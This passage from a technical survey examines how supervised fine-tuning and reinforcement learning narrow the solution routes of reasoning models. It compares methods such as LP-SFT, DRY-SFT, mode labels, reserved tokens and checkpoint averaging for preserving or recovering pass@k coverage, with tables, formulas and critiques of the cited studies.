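| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

This is coverage shrinkage in data that contain no routes at all, so arbitrary choices between routes can't have caused it. A model that can't work out an answer without writing steps has to guess, and training made it more confident in its guesses. (Guessing probably also explains the high pass@4k, since many MATH answers are small whole numbers.)

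Chen and colleagues explain the result with three lemmas. The first covers a single problem, where p is the chance of a correct answer and pass@N is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Raising p raises pass@N for every N, so pass@1 and pass@N can conflict only when there are several problems.

For the other two, rank a model's possible answers to each problem from most to least probable. Let pᵢ be the share of problems on which the answer ranked i is correct, and assume that higher-ranked answers are correct at least as often as lower-ranked ones. The lemmas bound the probability c that the model should give its top answer to maximise pass@N. If one of the first k answers is correct on at least a share 1 − ε of problems, then

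c ≤ 1 − (k − 1) / [(k − 1)^(N/(N−1)) · (p₁/(1 − p₁ − ε))^(1/(N−1)) + 1]

If p₁ is greater than p₂, then

c ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁ + p₂)s / (1 − p₁ + p₂ + p₂s), where s = (p₂/p₁)^(1/(N−1))

Both bounds fall as N grows, and the upper one approaches 1/k.

The same calculation applies to a branch point. Suppose route A works on 80% of problems, route B works on the other 20%, and the model can't distinguish the two groups. With only two options, the upper bound is exact. Always choosing route A is best only if the model gets a single attempt. The best probability of choosing it falls to 0.80 with two attempts, 0.61 with four and 0.52 with sixteen.

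Their remedy, direct coverage optimisation, replaces the SFT loss with

−ln(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

where p is now the model's probability for the recorded answer. At N = 1 this is the ordinary loss. For larger N, the gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by

F = Np(1 − p)^(N−1) / [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

At N = 8, F falls from 0.97 when p is 0.01 to 0.67 when p is 0.1 and 0.03 when p is 0.5, so an example has almost no further effect on the model once p is well above 1/N.

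This weakens the incentive to use a spurious cue. In the example of 1,000 problems with arbitrary routes, a cue lowered the ordinary loss per choice from 0.693 to 0.010. Under the new loss with N = 8, a model that gives each route a probability of 0.5 and executes both perfectly already has a loss of 0.004. The cue still predicts the recorded route, but using it can lower the loss by at most 0.004.

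On direct answers, the new loss made the model much less confident and improved pass@N at large N. The best training value of N was usually close to the number of attempts used in testing, and no single value was best for every number of attempts.

The probability of any particular long reasoning trace is tiny, so F would stay near 1 throughout training. Chen and colleagues instead sample attempts from the model and estimate its probability of reaching the right final answer by any trace. A problem that the model already solves by an unrecorded route then has little effect on training, which should help preserve that route.

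The gains on traces were modest. After five epochs, pass@64 was higher with the new loss than with the ordinary one (64.3% versus 60.9%), but pass@1 was lower (7.8% versus 9.9%). There was also little decline in pass@64 to prevent, because under the ordinary loss it had fallen by less than one percentage point after the third epoch.

Chen and colleagues also applied the loss to theorem proving, where a proof assistant checks each step. They limited the probability of each step to roughly 1/B, so that the model keeps about B options open. A particular four-step proof has a probability of about 1/B⁴, or 1 in 4,096 for B = 8, so keeping options open at every step can require many attempts. With about 4,000 attempts per theorem, no value of B beat ordinary training by more than about two percentage points on either test set.

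Combining five models trained with different values of B worked better, proving 62.2% of theorems from a Lean library, compared with 57.0% for the ordinary model with the same total number of attempts. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) instead encourages variety only at tokens where the reasoning might branch, which avoids using attempts on steps that have only one sensible continuation.

### Protecting the base model's alternatives

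*LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi et al., 2026) starts from the base model's probabilities for the next token. In one example, a solution reaches an equation and continues "Now, divide both sides by 17000". After "Now,", the base model gives "divide", "let" and "we" a probability of one third each. Ordinary SFT raises the probability of "divide" but doesn't constrain how the probabilities of the other two change.

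LP-SFT adds a term to the loss at each position t:

−ln pₜ(yₜ) + μ Σᵥ q̂ₜ(v) ln[q̂ₜ(v)/p̂ₜ(v)]

The sum is over the base model's ten most probable tokens, excluding the recorded token yₜ. Here q̂ₜ and p̂ₜ are the base and trained models' probabilities for these tokens, each rescaled to sum to one. The weight μ is 1 by default.

In the example, "let" and "we" each have a rescaled base probability of one half. The table compares two possible results of training, ignoring all other tokens.

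| "divide" | "let" | "we" | Ordinary loss | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 1.61 | 1.72 |

The first result has a much lower loss, even though it leaves the alternatives only 2% of the probability instead of 10%. The added term is designed to preserve the ratio between the alternatives but not their total probability. If the recorded token stayed in the set, the term would pull it back towards its base probability, and without the rescaling, the term would push probability onto the alternatives as a group.

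LP-SFT therefore does nothing directly to stop a spurious cue from moving nearly all the probability to the recorded route. However, it can keep other plausible routes more probable than nonsense, which the ordinary loss did not do in Thrampoulidis's linear model.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on a mixture of maths, code and general instructions. The table includes a competing method, ASFT, which keeps the model's whole distribution close to the base model's.

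| Model | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@16 | AIME 2021–26 pass@1 | AIME 2021–26 pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 69.5% | 89.4% | 7.0% | 26.1% |
| Standard SFT | 51.6% | 85.8% | 4.6% | 21.7% |
| ASFT | 54.6% | 82.8% | 4.1% | 21.1% |
| LP-SFT | 64.2% | 89.2% | 6.8% | 27.8% |

On MATH-500, standard SFT lowered the model's pass@1 by 17.9 points but its pass@16 by only 3.6. Narrowing onto fewer routes would usually lower pass@16 more than pass@1, so the model seems mostly to have become less reliable at problems it could already solve. LP-SFT prevented most of that loss.

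Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) study this loss of diversity in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They attribute it to neglect of rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting of what the model knew before, both of which can occur without a spurious cue.

Wang and colleagues also counted how many alternatives disappeared after fine-tuning on general instructions. Standard SFT pushed 3.7% to 13.3% of the tokens that had a probability of at least 5% in the base model below 0.1%, depending on the model. With LP-SFT, the share was 0.8% to 1.8%. Even standard SFT kept most alternatives available, but losing one at an early branch point can matter more than losing many later.

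LP-SFT depends on a good base model. With Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same instructions, standard SFT did better on maths, with a pass@16 of 45.8% on MATH-500 compared with 42.0% for LP-SFT. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger base models have more reliable preferences to preserve.

### Labelling the route

Training on several traces per problem doesn't always help by itself. *ProFit* (2026) compares training on one reference answer per prompt with training on three, and finds only marginal gains on some reasoning tasks and no consistent improvement. It attributes this to conflicts between the references. Putting a label before each trace can remove such conflicts, because the model can then learn a different continuation for each label.

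In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) tested labels on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 10, 10, 4 and 6 make 16 as (10 × 10 − 4) ÷ 6. Each training trace showed either a depth-first search, which follows one line of calculation to its end, or a breadth-first search, which extends many lines in parallel. Both searches skipped unpromising lines, so some puzzles were solvable by only one of them.

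When trained on one unlabelled trace per puzzle, the model used mostly one kind of search on many test puzzles. Balancing the two kinds in the training data reduced the skew, but the model still used one kind far more often on many puzzles. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with words and code.

Some of it may have been justified here, because Wu and colleagues picked a search method at random for each puzzle but kept the puzzle only if that search succeeded. A depth-first trace was therefore evidence that depth-first search works on that kind of puzzle, and a model could learn something useful from it.

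The labelled version put a marker for the type of search before each trace, and at test time half the attempts used each marker. Another version trained a separate model on each type. Both brought the share of breadth-first attempts close to one half on nearly every puzzle. If the two searches succeed with probabilities a and b, an even division of k attempts gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − a)^(k/2) · (1 − b)^(k/2)

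Wu and colleagues prove that dividing the attempts between the searches is always at least as good as picking a search at random for each attempt, but the advantage over an even random mixture is usually small. With a = 0, b = 0.2 and k = 8, dividing the attempts gives 59% and the random mixture 57%. A model that puts 99% of its probability on one search, which is equally likely to be the right or the wrong one, averages only 42%.

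At k = 1,024, dividing the samples exactly evenly between the searches, rather than mixing them evenly at random, changes the result by less than a tenth of a point. Yet using separate models raised pass@1024 by up to 20 points on puzzles where one of the searches almost always fails. Most of that gain must have another cause, most likely that the standard model had often committed to the wrong search. Training separate models on random halves of the data sometimes helped too, but less than dividing the data by search.

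Labels also helped on maths, where the two "modes" were two teachers. Training on an unlabelled mixture of both teachers' traces was no better than training on the better teacher alone, but labelled training beat both. In one experiment on AIME 2025, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with labels did as well with 256 attempts as the model with standard training did with 1,024. Reinforcement learning brought the two versions to the same pass@1, but the labelled version still had higher pass@k.

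A developer doesn't need to know the labels in advance. Wu and colleagues computed how each training example would change the model's weights and grouped examples with similar effects. The groups matched the two teachers almost perfectly (F1 score of 98.7%). But this result also shows that the method groups traces by whatever differs most between them, which may be a teacher's style rather than the solution route.

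### Reserved tokens that the traces compete for

*Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (Jia, Wang and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) presents set-supervised fine-tuning, which matches labels to traces during training. The method reserves six new tokens as labels and uses four traces per question. At each training step, it places each reserved token before each trace and computes the model's average loss on the trace's first 1,000 tokens. It then gives each trace a different token, choosing the assignment with the lowest total loss, and trains the model on those pairs.

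Suppose there are two tokens and two traces, with these losses:

| | Algebra trace | Program trace |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Token 2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Both traces have a lower loss after token 1, but only one can be assigned to it. Assigning token 1 to the algebra trace gives a total loss of 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3, and assigning it to the program trace gives 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the program trace gets token 1. Training on that pair makes similar programs more likely after token 1, so later programs will tend to get the same token.

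Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions, with traces from several teachers. One baseline treated the same traces as separate examples and chose their tokens at random. Another baseline kept the four traces together, like the full method, but assigned the tokens at random.

| Training | AIME 2024 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2024, vote of 32 | AIME 2025, vote of 32 |
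|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate examples, random tokens | 58.2% | 52.0% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Traces together, random tokens | 61.8% | 55.1% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Traces together, matched tokens | 64.1% | 58.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% |

Training without meaningful labels produced slightly more than half of the gain in pass@1. This may be because each update included all four traces for a question, so no single trace could pull the model towards its own route. Differences in training settings could also have contributed. With voting, the full method solved only two more problems on AIME 2024 and three more on AIME 2025.

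The matching gave the tokens distinct effects. All six led to traces of about the same accuracy and length after random assignment, but after matching, two led to shorter and less accurate traces than the other four. In a test where every question had traces from the same four sources, one token was matched only with DeepSeek-R1's traces and another only with Gemini's, although the model never received the sources' names. The tokens therefore seem to reflect the sources' styles at least as much as their routes.

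Pass@k was also higher at nearly every k up to 32. On AIME 2025, the baseline could match these results with a higher sampling temperature and more attempts, but this lowered its pass@1. This suggests that standard SFT had made the alternative traces less likely without removing them.

The model must also choose which reserved token to start with. Jia and colleagues trained only this choice with reinforcement learning, so that the model would pick a token because it had led to success on similar problems. Pass@1 rose from 38.9% to 42.1% on programming problems but by less than one percentage point on each of the two AIME tests.

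### A random number before each trace

In *Learning Diverse Responses with Prefix-Conditioned Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) also attribute lost diversity to training on several responses to the same prompt, which they say makes the responses interfere with one another. Their method, P-SFT, puts a different prefix before each response, such as the line "random state:" followed by a five-digit number that is redrawn each time the response appears in training. They report average increases of 5.3% in performance and 198.3% in diversity.

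This is puzzling because a number that changes every time carries no information about what follows, whereas a reserved token can come to represent a route. A model that minimised the loss perfectly would ignore the number. An earlier method that put arbitrary seeds before training examples had a similar effect, and the model produced varied outputs even when it always took its most probable next token. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* describes this success as unexpected and not yet understood. One possible explanation in the paper is that a fixed seed lets the model develop a single idea instead of considering several at once.

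Fan and colleagues also found that random prefixes increase diversity without any training, which suggests another possible explanation. If irrelevant text influences a model's choice of route, as the order of the equations did in the graph experiment of Nguyen and colleagues, then changing that text between attempts would vary the route, even if the model is very confident each time. The prefix would use the model's sensitivity to cues without removing it. This could be tested by adding random prefixes to the models trained on words and code. If the explanation is right, the prefixes should help the across-problem model more, because it has more confident choices to disturb.

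### Training on solutions written to be different

In the other data-based methods, the developer has to supply varied traces. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, have the model write them. In the first stage of their method, DRY-SFT, they have the model solve a problem, then show it its solution and ask for a different one, repeating this until they have five. In the second stage, they remove the earlier solutions from the prompt and fine-tune the model on each of the five as if it had written them independently. They don't check whether the solutions are correct.

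The control used five independent solutions per problem, written by the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The table shows results on three coding benchmarks, with changes from the original model in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Original pass@100 | DRY-SFT | Independent solutions | P-SFT | DRY-SFT, change in pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 85.1% | +10.8 | +0.7 | +1.0 | −2.2 |
| MBPP+ | 74.9% | +12.5 | +1.8 | +2.5 | −1.7 |
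| DS-1000 | 50.7% | +12.4 | −3.4 | −2.4 | −6.4 |

DRY-SFT overtook the original model on every benchmark within three attempts. It solved 244 of the 600 problems that the original failed in all 200 attempts, and missed 37 that the original solved. The gains also held on problems that Fithian and colleagues kept out of training.

This is a cleaner test of route variety than most comparisons of training sets. Both conditions used the same problems, writer and number of solutions, so the large difference must come from the solutions themselves. This result supports the suspicion that resampling a teacher adds little because the samples follow the same route.

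The programs also differed more in structure. Fithian and colleagues compared correct programs by the number of edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree into another's, scaled from 0 to 1. On HumanEval+, the average distance rose from 0.07 to 0.26, while the control's was 0.04. Renaming variables doesn't affect this measure, but replacing one kind of loop with another does, so some of the increase may not reflect new routes. Some of the additional solved problems could also come from the model reinterpreting an ambiguous task when it has to write something different.

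Raising the original model's temperature recovered only some of the effect. At the best setting, 2.6, the model reached a pass@100 of 91.0% on HumanEval+, compared with 96.0% for DRY-SFT, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Its correct programs were still less varied than DRY-SFT's, with an average distance of 0.175.

The weak P-SFT result in the table doesn't refute Fan and colleagues. The P-SFT run used the same independent solutions as the control, and those solutions contained little variety to preserve. Fithian and colleagues also left out the prefixes at test time.

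DRY-SFT works only where a model can write alternatives but rarely does so by default. Across nine models, those whose programs varied least gained most, and program variety accounted for 65% of the variation in gains. Some models that already wrote varied programs lost coverage. Since these were finished models, their lack of variety may have come from reinforcement learning or preference training as well as from SFT, so the result is little evidence of the cause.

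On both HumanEval+ and MBPP+, pass@100 was about one point lower after the third epoch than after the second, and the loss on held-out problems had begun to rise by then. The differences are small, but they fit the theory that a model's confidence keeps growing after it has learned what it can.

### Removing the cue or softening it

| Method | Several traces per problem | Base-model reference | Checker or known answers for training | Effect on a spurious cue |
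|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-limiting loss | No | No | Known answers | Cue remains, but confidence in it brings little benefit |
| LP-SFT | No | Yes | No | Cue remains, with no direct limit on confidence |
| Labels for known modes | No | No | No | Label can replace the cue for the labelled difference |
| Reserved tokens | Yes | No | No | Cue no longer predicts the first choice if the traces differ there |
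| Random prefixes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| DRY-SFT | Yes, written by the model | No | No | Cue no longer predicts the first choice if the solutions differ there |

Labels also remove the need for a cue, but unlike several traces per problem, they don't stop the cue from predicting the route. With one labelled trace per problem, the model could in principle learn to follow either the label or the cue. On Countdown it evidently learned the label, since changing the label changed the search. But a label distinguishes routes only by the property it records. If it identifies only the teacher, a cue can still determine which of that teacher's routes the model takes.

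None of these methods adds search steps that are missing from a trace. When only one branch works, writing the search into the trace, as Nguyen and colleagues did, is still the more direct remedy.

One experiment could test the claim about cues on all six methods. It would fine-tune a model on maths problems with one solution each, half of the solutions in words and half in code, and measure how often the model uses code on each new problem. For methods that need several traces, the second trace would use the same format as the first. LP-SFT should leave the problems split into two groups, the confidence-limiting loss should make the split less extreme, and format labels should remove it. Only Wu and colleagues have made a similar measurement for one of these methods, using Countdown.

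## Recovering lost routes after fine-tuning

A fall in pass@k doesn't show whether a model takes a route less often or carries it out less reliably. Suppose only route B solves a certain problem. Before fine-tuning, the model takes route B in half of its attempts and carries it out correctly in 60% of those. Fine-tuning might cut the chance of taking the route to 1% without changing how reliably the model carries it out, so each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. Or the model might still take the route half the time but succeed in only 1.2% of those attempts, which also gives 0.5 × 0.012 = 0.006. In both cases, pass@64 is about 32%.

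In the first case fine-tuning has suppressed the route, and in the second it has almost erased it. A developer could tell the two apart by forcing the model to start on route B, where it would succeed 60% of the time in the first case and 1.2% in the second. The developer can recover a suppressed route by changing how the model samples, but recovering an erased one takes new training.

### Sampling among the likeliest opening words

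Nguyen and colleagues ran a looser version of this test. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B on part of MetaMathQA, a set of reworded maths problems with solutions, and tested successive checkpoints on GSM8K. As in their other experiments, pass@k at larger k rose and then fell while pass@1 kept rising. They then started each attempt with a token drawn uniformly at random from the model's eight most probable opening tokens and let the model continue as usual. This made little difference at early checkpoints, but at later ones it gave a substantially higher pass@k than default sampling.

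A higher temperature also makes rare openings more common, but by less than an equal draw among eight tokens does. Suppose one opening has a probability of 1% and another has the remaining 99%. By default, the chance that at least one of eight attempts uses the rare opening is 8%. A temperature of 1.3 raises the opening's probability to 2.8% and the chance over eight attempts to 20%. A temperature of 1.6 raises them to 5.4% and 36%, and the equal draw raises them to 12.5% and 66%. A higher temperature also affects every later token, including the digits in a calculation.

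The table compares the equal draw with temperatures of 1.3 and 1.6, in that order.

| Model and epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, epoch 1 | 0.36 / 0.25 / 0.04 | 0.73 / 0.62 / 0.23 | 0.92 / 0.88 / 0.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, epoch 4 | 0.42 / 0.40 / 0.27 | 0.75 / 0.74 / 0.64 | 0.92 / 0.93 / 0.88 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, epoch 8 | 0.42 / 0.41 / 0.35 | 0.73 / 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.91 / 0.90 / 0.91 |
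| EvoLM-1B, epoch 1 | 0.08 / 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.33 |
| EvoLM-1B, epoch 4 | 0.16 / 0.11 / 0.07 | 0.47 / 0.42 / 0.30 | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.65 |
| EvoLM-1B, epoch 8 | 0.17 / 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.46 / 0.42 | 0.79 / 0.80 / 0.76 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that changing the opening works consistently better than raising the temperature, and that the gains come from the initial choice of route rather than from added randomness. But the big differences are at epoch 1, when there is little to recover. By epoch 8, when recovery matters most, a temperature of 1.3 does almost as well. For Qwen-2.5-0.5B, changing the opening is ahead by one point (about 13 of the 1,319 test questions) at both k = 8 and k = 64. For EvoLM-1B, the higher temperature is ahead by one point at k = 64.

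Growing confidence would explain why the columns converge. If fine-tuning only doubled all the scores that the model converts into probabilities, a temperature of 2 would exactly undo the change. A temperature that ruins the model's output at epoch 1 therefore does little harm at epoch 8, when the model is more confident.

So the table is weak evidence that the loss happens at the first word, but fairly good evidence that fine-tuning suppresses the lost routes, since both methods keep pass@64 close to its peak without changing the weights. Some of the recovered problems may not involve a new route, though, because a different first word can also lead to the same algebra, phrased differently.

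### Branching in the middle of a trace

Solutions can also branch after the opening, and *Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) samples from one of these later points. The model first writes up to 2,048 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. The method then picks the position where the model seems least confident, samples 32 continuations from there and takes a majority vote. Across three models and three benchmarks, this used 3% to 30% fewer tokens than sampling 32 complete traces, usually with similar accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 81.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 80.1% for complete traces, but a distilled DeepSeek model fell from 66.9% to 62.1% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

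Al-Khalili and colleagues also found that accuracy was often higher on problems where the chosen branching point came later, and they suggest that branching at the start may not be the best default. But this compares different problems, and those with later branching points may be easier.

It is also doubtful that the method finds real branch points. Its confidence score is the average log-probability of the ten most probable tokens. That average is −2.3 when all ten are equally likely and −6.2 when one token has a probability of 99.1% and the others 0.1% each. The published formula chooses the lowest score, so it would select positions where the model is nearly certain. In a test with one model, choosing the highest score instead gave the same accuracy.

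The method can't restore a route that the beginning of the trace has ruled out, because all 32 continuations share that beginning. Al-Khalili and colleagues also measured votes rather than coverage, and didn't compare models before and after fine-tuning.

### What a late checkpoint still contains

To see what narrows during SFT, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B for ten epochs on 30,000 reworded maths problems and sampled 100 traces for each GSM8K test question. They measured the share of distinct final answers, the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and, using embeddings, how much the traces differed in meaning. All three kinds of diversity fell steadily, and the model came to put most of its probability on a single trace per question.

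The sequence of operations is a reasonable stand-in for the route on problems this simple. For three tickets at $12 with $4 off each, (12 − 4) × 3 and 12 × 3 − 4 × 3 give different sequences. But the count also includes wrong calculations, so it falls partly because the model makes fewer mistakes.

Another of their measurements is directly relevant to erasure. For Qwen-2.5-0.5B, they ranked each question's possible final answers by total probability over all traces, then checked whether the correct answer was among the top k. This gives the best pass@k that any way of choosing k answers from that ranking could achieve. The table compares it with ordinary sampling at the best temperature they tried.

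| Method and checkpoint | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, best checkpoint for each k | 56.5% | 66.6% | 76.0% |
| Ordinary sampling, last checkpoint | 54.7% | 64.8% | 73.7% |
| Top k distinct answers, best checkpoint for each k | 76.0% | 83.2% | 90.1% |
| Top k distinct answers, last checkpoint | 73.0% | 81.4% | 87.8% |

At the end of SFT, the correct answer was still among the eight most probable answers for 87.8% of questions, only 2.3 points below the best checkpoint. Ordinary sampling misses many of these correct answers because it keeps repeating the most probable ones.

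Long training didn't necessarily cause the repetition, though. At k = 8, the gap between the two methods is 14.1 points at both the best checkpoint and the last. The table also covers answers rather than routes. A correct answer can still appear in eighth place because one neglected route leads to it, or because a faulty calculation sometimes produces it.

### Averaging early and late weights

Dang and colleagues also recovered coverage by averaging two checkpoints. They took the weights after the first epoch, w₀, and the weights at a later step, wₜ, and used

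w = ½w₀ + ½wₜ

This is a variant of WiSE-FT, an existing method for keeping fine-tuned models reliable on unfamiliar data. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. Its pass@1 and pass@k both kept rising as wₜ came from later in training, whereas the unaveraged model's pass@k fell. Sampling the unaveraged model at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.6 did not raise its pass@k to the averaged model's level.

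To explain the difference, Dang and colleagues split pass@k into the average error rate across problems, e, and the variance of the success rate, v. At k = 2 the split is exact. Two attempts at a problem with error rate r both fail with probability r², and the average of r² is e² + v, so

average pass@2 = 1 − e² − v

For larger k, e and v give the upper bound described earlier. SFT lowered e but raised v. Raising the temperature lowered v but raised e again, while averaging the weights lowered both.

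As an invented example, a late checkpoint with e = 0.40 and v = 0.15 has a pass@2 of 0.69. If a higher temperature changes these values to 0.46 and 0.09, pass@2 rises only to 0.70. If averaging instead changes them to 0.37 and 0.10, pass@2 rises to 0.76.

A linear model shows how weight averaging could do better than temperature, because averaging the model's weights also averages its scores. Suppose one score controls the choice between two equally good routes, another controls each arithmetic step, and a score of s gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

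| Model | Route score | Probability of favoured route | Arithmetic score | Ten steps all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 1 | 0.73 | 5 | 0.94 |
| Late checkpoint | 5 | 0.993 | 6 | 0.98 |
| Late checkpoint at temperature 5/3 | 3 | 0.95 | 3.6 | 0.76 |
| Average of the two checkpoints | 3 | 0.95 | 5.5 | 0.96 |

Raising the temperature shrinks the route score and the arithmetic score by the same factor, so the model varies its routes more but also makes more arithmetic mistakes. Averaging the two checkpoints halves only the changes between them. Late training changed the route score a lot and the arithmetic score very little, so the averaged model regains variety and stays accurate.

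This supports the view that late training suppressed the neglected routes rather than erasing them. If it had overwritten the skills behind those routes, undoing half of the change would more likely leave the skills partly broken than raise pass@k above the early checkpoint's. But half of the averaged model comes from the early checkpoint, so the routes may have survived only in that checkpoint. The toy model also can't explain why averaging improves pass@1 over the late checkpoint. Counting the different sequences of operations in the averaged model's correct traces would show whether the routes had come back.

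In Fithian and colleagues' work on DRY-SFT, models that rarely varied their programs wrote different ones once the prompt contained their earlier attempts, without any change to their weights.

In a larger test, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. Pass@k on AIME 2024 never fell during training, but its growth slowed. Averaging the checkpoints from the third and last epochs again improved both pass@1 and pass@k, so the method can help even when fine-tuning hasn't reduced pass@k.

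### What reinforcement learning does with a neglected route

The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning. When Dang and colleagues continued training with GRPO, the averaged model reached a higher pass@1 with less data than either the early or the last checkpoint. To explain why the starting point matters, they analyse a model that repeatedly picks one of several options. One option always earns a reward of 0, and the others always earn 1.

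Suppose the model picks good option A 60% of the time, good option B 30% and the wrong option 10%. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, raises the score of a rewarded option and lowers the others. On average, a good option's score rises by the step size times its own probability times the probability of the wrong option. That is 0.06 times the step size for A and 0.03 for B, so A's lead over B grows even though both are equally good.

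Once the model stops making mistakes, the gap between the two scores stays the same on average, but it still moves by chance, and nothing pulls the model back towards an even split. For example, starting from an even split with a step size of 0.5, one reward for A raises its probability to 62%, and a second raises it to 71%.

Dang and colleagues state a theorem that one good option eventually takes all the probability, both under REINFORCE and under a simplified GRPO. One step of the proof looks wrong for REINFORCE, because it requires the odds of the trailing option to fall on average with every update. In the example, when A is at 62%, the odds of B against A are 0.61, and they rise to an average of 0.69 after the next update. One option can dominate for very long stretches, but the proof doesn't rule out a later reversal. GRPO stops updating once mistakes disappear.

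Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE with this penalty converges, the good options keep the proportions they had in the starting model, so diversity among them can't increase. A and B would stay at two to one, or at 89 to 1 if SFT had already pushed them there.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to whole traces and adds the effect of limited sampling. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each trace's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the estimated reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies a probability by 7.4 before rescaling. But a correct trace earns a reward only if the model samples it. In 16 attempts, a trace with a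 20% probability has a 97% chance of appearing at least once, and one with a 1% probability has a 15% chance.

The table treats each route as a single trace, starting from the 89-to-1 split.

| | Route A | Route B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| After training, if both routes appeared in the sample | 97.4% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| After training, if only route A appeared | 98.4% | 0.15% | 1.5% |

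Gai and colleagues use the term "selection bias" for the effect of limited sampling. They also describe a "reinforcement bias", in which common correct traces gain more probability than rare ones. In the second row, A gains more probability than B, but their ratio stays at 89 to 1, so reinforcement bias doesn't narrow the mixture by itself. Their measure of diversity among correct traces wouldn't change either. The mixture narrows because the sample misses B, so a route too rare to be sampled is effectively lost to reinforcement learning.

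Neglect of good routes can't explain every loss of coverage during reinforcement learning. Coverage also shrank in the graph runs of Nguyen and colleagues, where only one branch works, so there are no other good routes to neglect.

Gai and colleagues propose a remedy called differential smoothing, which gives correct traces an extra reward of −γ ln p, so rarer traces get a larger reward. In the formula above, this raises each correct trace's starting probability to the power 1 − γ/β. With γ = β/2, a ratio of 89 to 1 becomes 9.4 to 1. Wrong traces get the opposite adjustment, which penalises rarer ones more and is meant to improve accuracy.

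They compared a model trained this way with one trained with ordinary GRPO and with the starting model. The table shows the percentage-point change in pass@k from the starting model.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 64 | k = 1,024 | k = 2,048 | k = 4,096 | k = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +9.5 | +8.8 | +5.1 | +0.7 | −2.6 | −3.8 |
| GRPO with differential smoothing | +12.7 | +8.3 | +6.8 | +4.0 | +1.9 | +1.6 |

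Ordinary GRPO fell below the starting model only after more than 2,000 attempts per problem, so a test with 64 or 256 attempts would not have shown the loss. But with that many attempts, some of the starting model's successes are probably lucky guesses.

Gai and colleagues found that rewarding variety in all traces, right or wrong, helped only on tasks with many solutions. It lowered pass@8 by 9 points on logic puzzles with an average of 1.5 solutions and by 6 points on maths problems with an average of 3.7. It raised pass@8 by 1 point on a version of Countdown with an average of 6.5 solutions and by 3.4 points on one with 15.7.

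Karouzos and colleagues suggest that dropping the penalty lets GRPO recover answers that earlier training suppressed. Diversity rose slightly during the last stage of their Think line, which used no penalty. The theorem about one option taking over seems to predict the opposite, but it assumes that all good options are equally good and that training never stops. In a short run, if the dominant answer often fails and a rarer one succeeds, GRPO shifts probability to the rarer one, and can shift more without a penalty.

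### Locked or lost

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves diversity "merely locked" behind badly calibrated choices. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, by changing only how a finished model generates text. Much of this disagreement arises because they measured different things.

| | Nguyen and colleagues | Karouzos and colleagues |
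|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, after SFT on maths | 7 billion parameters, after each stage of Olmo 3 training |
| Change when generating | Random choice among eight openings | Empty block in place of the reasoning |
| Outcome | Pass@k up to k = 64 | Differences among 16 final answers |
| Earlier loss on maths | Pass@k had fallen | Answers had become more alike, but pass@16 hadn't fallen |

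The Olmo models had not lost coverage on maths, at least at k = 16, so a new sampling method had none to restore. Every model in the study solved 94% to 97% of the GSM8K questions within 16 attempts. The small models, however, could regain coverage without their final answers looking more varied, because two routes to the same number often end in the same closing sentence.

The conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues is also broader than their test. The only change they tried when generating text was removing the written reasoning, which made summaries more varied. They kept the temperature at 0.6 throughout, so they can't say whether a higher one would have helped. Removing the reasoning takes away the part of the output where most routes differ, rather than pushing the model towards a neglected route.

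The claim that coverage is only locked also rests on narrow evidence: two small models, one set of easy maths problems, and an intervention that changes the first word rather than the route. This evidence doesn't show that sampling can restore everything. Even with the varied openings, pass@64 for Qwen-2.5-0.5B fell from 0.93 at epoch 2 to 0.91 at epoch 8. The share of questions with the correct answer in the top eight fell by a similar amount in Dang and colleagues' experiment.

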